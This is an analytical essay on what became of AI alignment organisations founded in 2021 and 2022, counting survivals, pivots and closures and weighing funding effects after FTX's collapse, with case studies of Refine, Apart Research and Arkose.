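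Shimi blamed the failure on his own choices. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the closely related rationalist community, so the applicants were too much alike. Finding a linguist or a sociologist would have taken deliberate effort. He had also needed people who wanted to start at once, could cope with the hardships of independent research, produced their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Every participant was weak in at least one of these areas.

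Participants had spent much of their time discussing two of Shimi's own ideas and getting feedback on theirs. He now also thought they should have begun with a quick tour of current research and exercises in finding flaws in it. They would have understood the alignment problem sooner, and he would have spent less time translating their ideas into a form relevant to it.

He announced that he had no plans for another cohort and gave three reasons:

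- **Effort.** A programme that really aimed at his target would take more work than the first one had.
- **Other programmes.** MATS was already training many conceptual researchers and seemed willing to use some of Refine's ideas.
- **His own research.** Shimi thought his team's work at Conjecture, on how to approach the alignment problem in the first place, was more important and more neglected than training people.

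The third reason also led Shimi to question Refine's goal. Training new researchers to find new approaches leaves the hardest questions to them. That might make sense if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas, but he thought time was short and he had a plan. He also considered himself worse at this kind of work than almost everyone else he knew who did it.

In the comments on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, readers questioned whether MATS was a substitute. One pointed out that MATS matched each newcomer with a mentor and put less weight on radically new ideas. Shimi replied that he had shared his thinking with the MATS organisers and expected them to use some of it. He thought MATS would mainly fall short in recruiting people from very different backgrounds, though PIBBSS, the fellowship for people from other sciences, might manage that. When he conceived of Refine,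 most of these programmes either didn't exist or weren't well established, and people outside America had none they could attend in person.

The dates don't show whether FTX's collapse influenced Shimi. The cohort finished in October, FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and he published his account on 24 November. He didn't say when he had made the decision, so he could have made it as soon as the cohort ended or after seeing what was happening to the field's funding.

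Shimi called his research more neglected than training, "at least in the current climate". The rest of his account suggests that he meant the number of training programmes that had started, though he might have meant the sudden shortage of money.

Conjecture had a link to FTX. A copy of its launch announcement on Longterm Wiki lists Bankman-Fried among its investors, along with Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. But Conjecture had several other backers and kept growing, from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, so it doesn't seem to have needed to cancel a small programme to save money.

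Shimi's stated reasons are fairly convincing because they include an embarrassing result that he could have concealed by citing the funding crisis instead. They would also have applied if money had been plentiful, since a second grant wouldn't have given him more time for his research or made him think he was good at running training programmes.

The funding shift therefore probably did not cause Refine to end. The collapse may have hastened the decision by a few weeks, and it would have made the decision hard to reverse, because a second cohort would have needed new money just as the Long-Term Future Fund was raising its standards for grants. Shimi would also have had to explain why the first cohort had missed its target completely. Refine counts as closed rather than merged, because MATS took on some of its ideas but not its team or its participants as a group.

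## What became of the whole cohort: a count

Nineteen groups met the cohort's conditions and left enough public evidence to classify. By late 2026, 15 of them had survived, two had pivoted, one had merged and one had closed. That is a very high survival rate for young organisations, but groups that disappeared early are hard to find, so the true rate is probably lower.

Several well-known groups don't qualify for the cohort. AI Safety Support began in 2020. Cavendish Labs, a research community in Vermont, has an uncertain founding date and also works on preventing pandemics. The NYU Alignment Research Group ran from 2022 to 2024, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, but it was a university laboratory, and outsiders can't tell how much of its cost donors covered.

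Investors funded Conjecture and Aligned AI, a small company in Oxford. The same list shows both as active in 2025, with about ten people at Conjecture and two at Aligned AI. Conjecture had at least 22 employees in mid-2023, so it has probably shrunk, unless the list counts only its safety researchers.

Four of the 19 groups are borderline members of the cohort. Epoch AI studies trends in AI more than alignment, BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses on policy as well as research, and the aims of Encultured AI's backers are unknown. ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research, probably held its first course around the end of 2022, so it only just fits the date range.

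### The 19 groups

In the table, OP is Open Philanthropy, SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund and LTFF is the Long-Term Future Fund. The funding columns cover only 2021 and 2022, because a later grant may be a result of a group's survival rather than its cause. "Listed" means the FTX Future Fund announced a grant but no public record confirms the payment.

| Group | Began | Legal home | Known funders besides FTX | FTX money | Outcome | Latest sign of activity |
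|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | own charity | OP, SFF, LTFF | $1.25 million, returned | survived | research contest, 2026 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | own charity | OP, SFF | none known | survived | conference, April 2026 |
| MATS | 2021 | hosts at first | OP, LTFF | none known | survived | 98 scholars, summer 2025 |
| Constellation | 2021 | Redwood at first | not traced | none known | survived | about 18 staff, 2025 |
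| FAR.AI | 2021 | sponsor, then own charity | OP, SFF | $250,000 listed, for a prize | survived | tests of a new model, May 2026 |
| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | unclear | SFF | none known | survived | newsletter, February 2026 |
| Nonlinear | 2021 | sponsor | SFF | $250,000 listed | survived | grant round, March 2024 |
| ALTER | 2021 | own charity | SFF, LTFF | $520,000 listed | pivoted | progress report, mid-2026 |
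| Encultured AI | 2021 | company | none known | none known | pivoted | still had a chief executive, spring 2026 |
| PIBBSS | 2021 or 2022 | unclear | LTFF | none known | survived | about 5 staff, 2025 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | by 2022 | Czech association | SFF | none known | survived | about 5 staff, 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | own charity | OP | at least $6.5 million | survived | about 10 staff, 2025 |
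| Epoch AI | 2022 | sponsor at first | OP | none known | survived | about 25 staff, 2025 |
| Apart Research | 2022 | sponsor | OP | $95,000 listed | survived | appeal for funds, late 2025 |
| SaferAI | 2022 | own charity | SFF | none known | survived | standards work, mid-2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 | unclear | not traced | none known | survived | course, February 2026 |
| ARENA | late 2022 | unclear | not traced | none known | survived | directory entry, March 2026 |
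| AI Safety Hub | 2022 | unclear | OP | none known | merged | successor programme |
| Refine | 2022 | Conjecture | LTFF | none known | closed | final account, November 2022 |

The evidence in the last column varies in quality. The staff figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, whose compiler estimated them from the groups' websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the list counted 10 people there, when about 18 did technical work. The figures are rough, but they show that someone looked at each group's website in 2025 and thought the group was active.

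A bare directory entry is weaker evidence. In March 2026, one online directory still listed the NYU Alignment Research Group as active, about two years after its recorded closure. ARENA's row depends on such an entry.

### The groups without a section of their own

Redwood Research grew fast, ran training courses for engineers, and then cut back. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, mentioned the cutback in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) but thought the group had mostly been a success because it had at least trained a lot of good researchers. Redwood now concentrates on AI control, getting useful work from an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm. In April 2026, Redwood and FAR.AI held a two-day conference on AI control for 200 people. Redwood counts as a survivor because it still does alignment research, though its methods have changed.

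The Center for AI Safety had the worst luck with funders of any group in the table, losing first FTX and then Open Philanthropy. It survived, but it is unclear which donors replaced them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it as both a technical group and an advocacy group, with five people under each heading, so one could reasonably argue that it has half pivoted to advocacy.

ALTER, the Israeli non-profit, is the hardest case to classify. It employed Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician with her own theory of alignment. According to its mid-year report (ALTER, 2026), its main work is now AI policy, especially technical standards, and Kosoy's team has become largely separate, with its own funding until about the end of 2027. ALTER helped with a nearly final international standard on human oversight of AI. The standard makes clear that a company can't meet the oversight requirement just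 by naming a person to be in charge.

ALTER counts as a pivot because the alignment research that put it in the cohort now happens mostly elsewhere. But policy was part of its plan from the start, so it could almost as reasonably be called a survivor. It has tentative funding until the end of 2028, which is unusual security for a small group.

The AI Objectives Institute had about 16 staff in 2025. It sent out newsletters in June 2025 and February 2026, according to the newsletter database Reletter. PIBBSS and the Prague group, Alignment of Complex Systems, had about five people each in 2025. Both still have roughly their original aims; the Prague group's is to study systems in which many people and AIs interact.

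Much less is known about Nonlinear. *Interactive AI Governance Map* thanks it for paying for the work and relays a message that Nonlinear's latest funding round would close on 29 March 2024. Directories still list Nonlinear, including a programme of grants for people who campaign about AI risk, but this doesn't prove that it has made any grants recently.

AI Safety Hub's research programme, Safety Labs, appears to have become LASR Labs, which Arcadia Impact runs in London. Participants work in small teams for three months and write an academic paper. AI Safety Hub counts as merged because the programme moved as a unit and continues under another organisation.

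### Moving the doubtful cases

The main count depends on several judgements that could have gone the other way. The next table recounts the outcomes under different assumptions.

| Version | Groups | Survived | Pivoted | Merged | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 19 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous | 19 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harsh | 19 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Without borderline members | 15 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

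The generous version counts ALTER as a survivor. The harsh version counts SaferAI and the Center for AI Safety as pivots to policy and advocacy. It is also based on the assumptions that Nonlinear has quietly stopped and that too little of AI Safety Hub survived to call it a merger. The last version leaves out Epoch AI, BlueDot Impact, Encultured AI and ARENA.

Between 63% and 84% of the groups survived, depending on how strictly they are counted. Even the stricter count includes only three closures, and two of those are guesses. Refine is the only group in the table that certainly stopped, and its organiser's reasons for ending it had little to do with money.

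### Funders, FTX money and host institutions

If a group's funding in 2022 determined its fate, groups with several funders should have done better than groups with one, and groups that took FTX money should have done worse than the rest. The table below uses the main count. A group counts as hosted if another organization held its money or housed it at any time.

| | Groups | Survived | Pivoted | Merged | Closed |
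|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more of the four funders | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the four | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None traced | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FTX money paid or listed | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No known FTX money | 13 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hosted | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Own legal body from the start | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal home unclear | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Groups with two or more funders did a little better than groups with one, but chance could easily explain the difference. Of the 15 groups with at least one known funder, three did not survive. If those three had been a random draw, how often would at most one of them have come from the eight groups with several funders? There are 455 ways to choose three groups out of 15. In 35 of them all three come from the seven groups with one funder, and in 168 exactly one comes from the other eight:

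(35 + 168) ÷ 455 = 45%

A gap at least this large would appear almost half the time even if the number of funders made no difference. If ALTER counts as a survivor, all eight groups with several funders survived, but a result like that would still occur by chance one time in five.

The comparison is also weak because funders choose groups they think will do well, so a group with three funders may have been stronger to begin with. The same problem affects the FTX figures. Five of the six groups with FTX grants survived, a slightly higher share than among the other 13, but this doesn't show that FTX money protected them. The grants also ranged from $95,000 to at least $6.5 million, and it isn't clear that FTX paid the grants to four of the six groups.

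The figures for hosts are more interesting, but they rest on equally few cases. The one hosted group that closed was a programme inside a company, which is easy to end because its organiser can decide not to run it again. Both groups that pivoted were separate legal entities. A charity or company has staff and donors or investors who may want it to continue even after its first idea is exhausted, while a hosted programme usually has no reason to exist apart from its original purpose. With only two pivots and one closure, this explanation is no more than plausible.

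### The groups that left no trace

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows how badly a list made from current websites can miss failures. Twelve of the 19 groups appear in its two tables, and all 12 survived, so a count based only on those tables would give a survival rate of 100%. The other seven are ALTER, Nonlinear, ARENA, AI Safety Hub, BlueDot Impact, Encultured AI and Refine. Only three of them survived, and the seven include every group that pivoted, merged or closed.

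It is reasonable to leave a health care company off a list of AI safety groups. But omitting Refine is a clear case of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from what remains. The list also omits Arkose, which announced its closure in 2025.

Published research also helps show which groups are still working. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) surveyed a year's alignment papers and forum posts, which are better evidence that a group is active than a working website. However, each entry received only about two hours of work, and a search for papers will miss groups that run a shared office or a training course. Some directories list discontinued projects, but the best-known directory dates only from 2023, so it could easily have missed a group that folded in 2022.

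Old grant lists are more useful for this purpose because funders wrote them before anyone knew which groups would last, but they have gaps too. The FTX Future Fund's public list leaves out most of its early regrants, the kind of grant a new and obscure group would have received. The recipients on the list can also be hard to trace. One regrant gave $272,000 to several researchers and a consulting firm for a model of how AI risks might arise, and another award gave $100,000 to one person for introductory teaching materials. Either could have been the start of an organisation or a single project that finished.

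The count covers only what happened to groups after someone agreed to fund them. It leaves out rejected applicants, because a group that planned to start in 2022, applied to all four funders and got nothing usually has no page, tax filing or closing notice.

How many failures would have to be missing to make the cohort ordinary? About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to long-running figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A business that changes its product still counts as open, so the fair comparison is with the 17 of 19 groups that survived or pivoted, or 89%. To bring that down to half, there would have to be 34 groups in all:

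34 − 19 = 15 missing groups

all of which had started in 2021 or 2022 and then disappeared. A handful of lost groups seems likely, but 15 seems too many, given that most of the small grants on the public lists went to individuals who weren't trying to build an organisation. The cohort probably did survive better than ordinary businesses. It had an easier start, though, since most of these groups already had a six-figure grant, while many new businesses begin with only their owner's savings.

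### Trouble came later than expected

In the 18 months after FTX failed, up to May 2024, no group in the table is known to have closed because it ran out of money, although this should have been the most dangerous time for the cohort. Refine ended in the first of those months, and AI Safety Hub's programme seems to have changed hands by the end of the period. AI Safety Support, which isn't in the table, did close in those 18 months because it ran out of money.

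The cohort's most serious public emergency came in 2025, when Apart Research launched an appeal to raise $954,800 in three weeks and warned that it might have to disband its team. Apart runs weekend research contests and then helps the best participants turn their ideas into papers. The money would have covered about 12 months at roughly $80,000 a month, with almost three-quarters going to eight full-time staff.

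A donor who had given about $300 the previous December started a forum discussion, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, to ask why the group had no reserves and whether it had hired too fast. A member of Apart's leadership replied that the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down a request Apart had felt confident about, because the fund was short of money. Apart said its application was the second-highest rated of those its grantmaker handled, but was too large to pay for. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and slow answers from funders had left little time to look elsewhere.

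The reply also listed mistakes. Apart had planned its growth assuming that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, but the rise stopped in 2025. Apart thought it should perhaps have stayed at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also thought it should have kept track of its funders' finances and met the funders in person in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered their doubts before they decided.

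Apart had no trouble getting money for particular research projects, but it lacked general support. For that it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the same three funders that remained in November 2022. So a group with dozens of sponsors could still lose its staff if one or two funders turned it down.

One reader wondered whether Open Philanthropy had withdrawn support from Apart and scared off other funders, as the reader believed had happened to a policy group that had just collapsed. Apart replied that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn nothing and that its few small grants had been pivotal. Another reader doubted the story about the policy group, because several funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the group and declined for their own reasons.

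Apart also argued that the field takes rejection too seriously, noting that about 40 of the first 60 investors Amazon approached had declined. This is a weak argument, because nobody remembers the companies that failed after 40 investors turned them down. Apart is more convincing when it says that charities in other fields spend years courting wealthy donors, and that alignment groups never learned to because a few large funders had supported them from the beginning.

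Apart Research survived, and later in 2025 it said it was working at capacity and needed more money to take on all the qualified people who applied. Its founder, Esben Kran, became chairman of the board and interim chief executive while he built a for-profit sister organisation called Seldon, and Apart Research began looking for his replacement.

Arkose, which began working with experienced professionals too late to be part of the cohort, did not survive. In its last appeal, it wrote that several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their bar. Without the funding it needed for salaries, it chose to close rather than redesign its work. Asked why its good survey results hadn't persuaded funders, Arkose could only guess that they feared a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off the subject. The results were also weaker than they looked. *Arkose is closing* notes that the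 78% who said a call had sped up their involvement came from the 52% who gave feedback straight away, so they made up about 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to.

### Whether the field needed more groups

In 2023, while many of these groups were looking for money, Hobbhahn argued that there were too few such groups. He admitted that he was biased, having just started Apollo Research. His main evidence was the number of good people existing groups turned away. He guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many capable applicants as places. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one covered people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Existing groups weren't growing fast enough to take them, and working alone on short grants didn't suit most people, especially those with families.

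He thought failures would do little harm, because even if more than half of the new groups failed, their staff would have learned something and could move to the remaining groups. He suggested that funders offer a quick "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to work together for six months. He thought few people were founding groups because money had become scarcer after FTX collapsed, people who could both lead research and run an organisation were rare, and funders had grown cautious after some earlier grants turned out badly.

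One reader's story fitted the argument well. He had led a machine learning team, spent a year and a half on independent alignment research and applied to many groups without success. He later added that he had found a good job through the discussion.

Ajeya Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to give more but would be harder to persuade than Hobbhahn hoped. It was short of staff, and it had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change careers. Young, inexperienced founders had often brought complications that academic grants did not, and Open Philanthropy hadn't had time to work out a policy on them. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund expected to prioritise existing grantees and independent researchers over most new organisations, even if the fund's donations doubled. He thought most other funders lacked either the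 expertise or the nerve to back technical projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over.

Other readers debated whether more groups would be good at all. One thought each new organisation was another place where dangerous findings could leak, research could accidentally speed up AI, or staff could fall out. He or she wanted new teams to work under established ones. Another had once preferred that existing groups grow, but changed his mind after talking to people who ran them. Large groups are slow to change direction, and a mistake by one team can damage the reputation of all the others.

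Hobbhahn had said that a new group didn't need a great research plan and could begin by repeating or extending other people's work. A critic also objected that this left out trying to understand the problem better and form new ideas. Refine had tried that the year before and failed by its organiser's own standard, so the critic may have been right about what was missing, but there may have been no easy way to supply it.

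Far fewer than half of the cohort's known groups failed, which gives Hobbhahn some support. But a low failure rate can also mean that funders backed only safe choices, which was close to his complaint, or that nobody recorded the failures. It also does not show whether the surviving groups made AI any safer.

Founding dates give a rough idea of what happened next. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 14 technical groups that began in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The 2023 count includes the Prague group, which is older, and METR, which is a spin-off, so the dip that year was really a little deeper. Several of the 2024 groups were companies with products to sell, a route Hobbhahn had recommended to founders who could find investors with the right aims.

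He wanted the number of people working on AI safety to rise tenfold every two years, but the field has grown much more slowly. The list's compiler estimates that the number in technical work grew by 21% a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 12 years.
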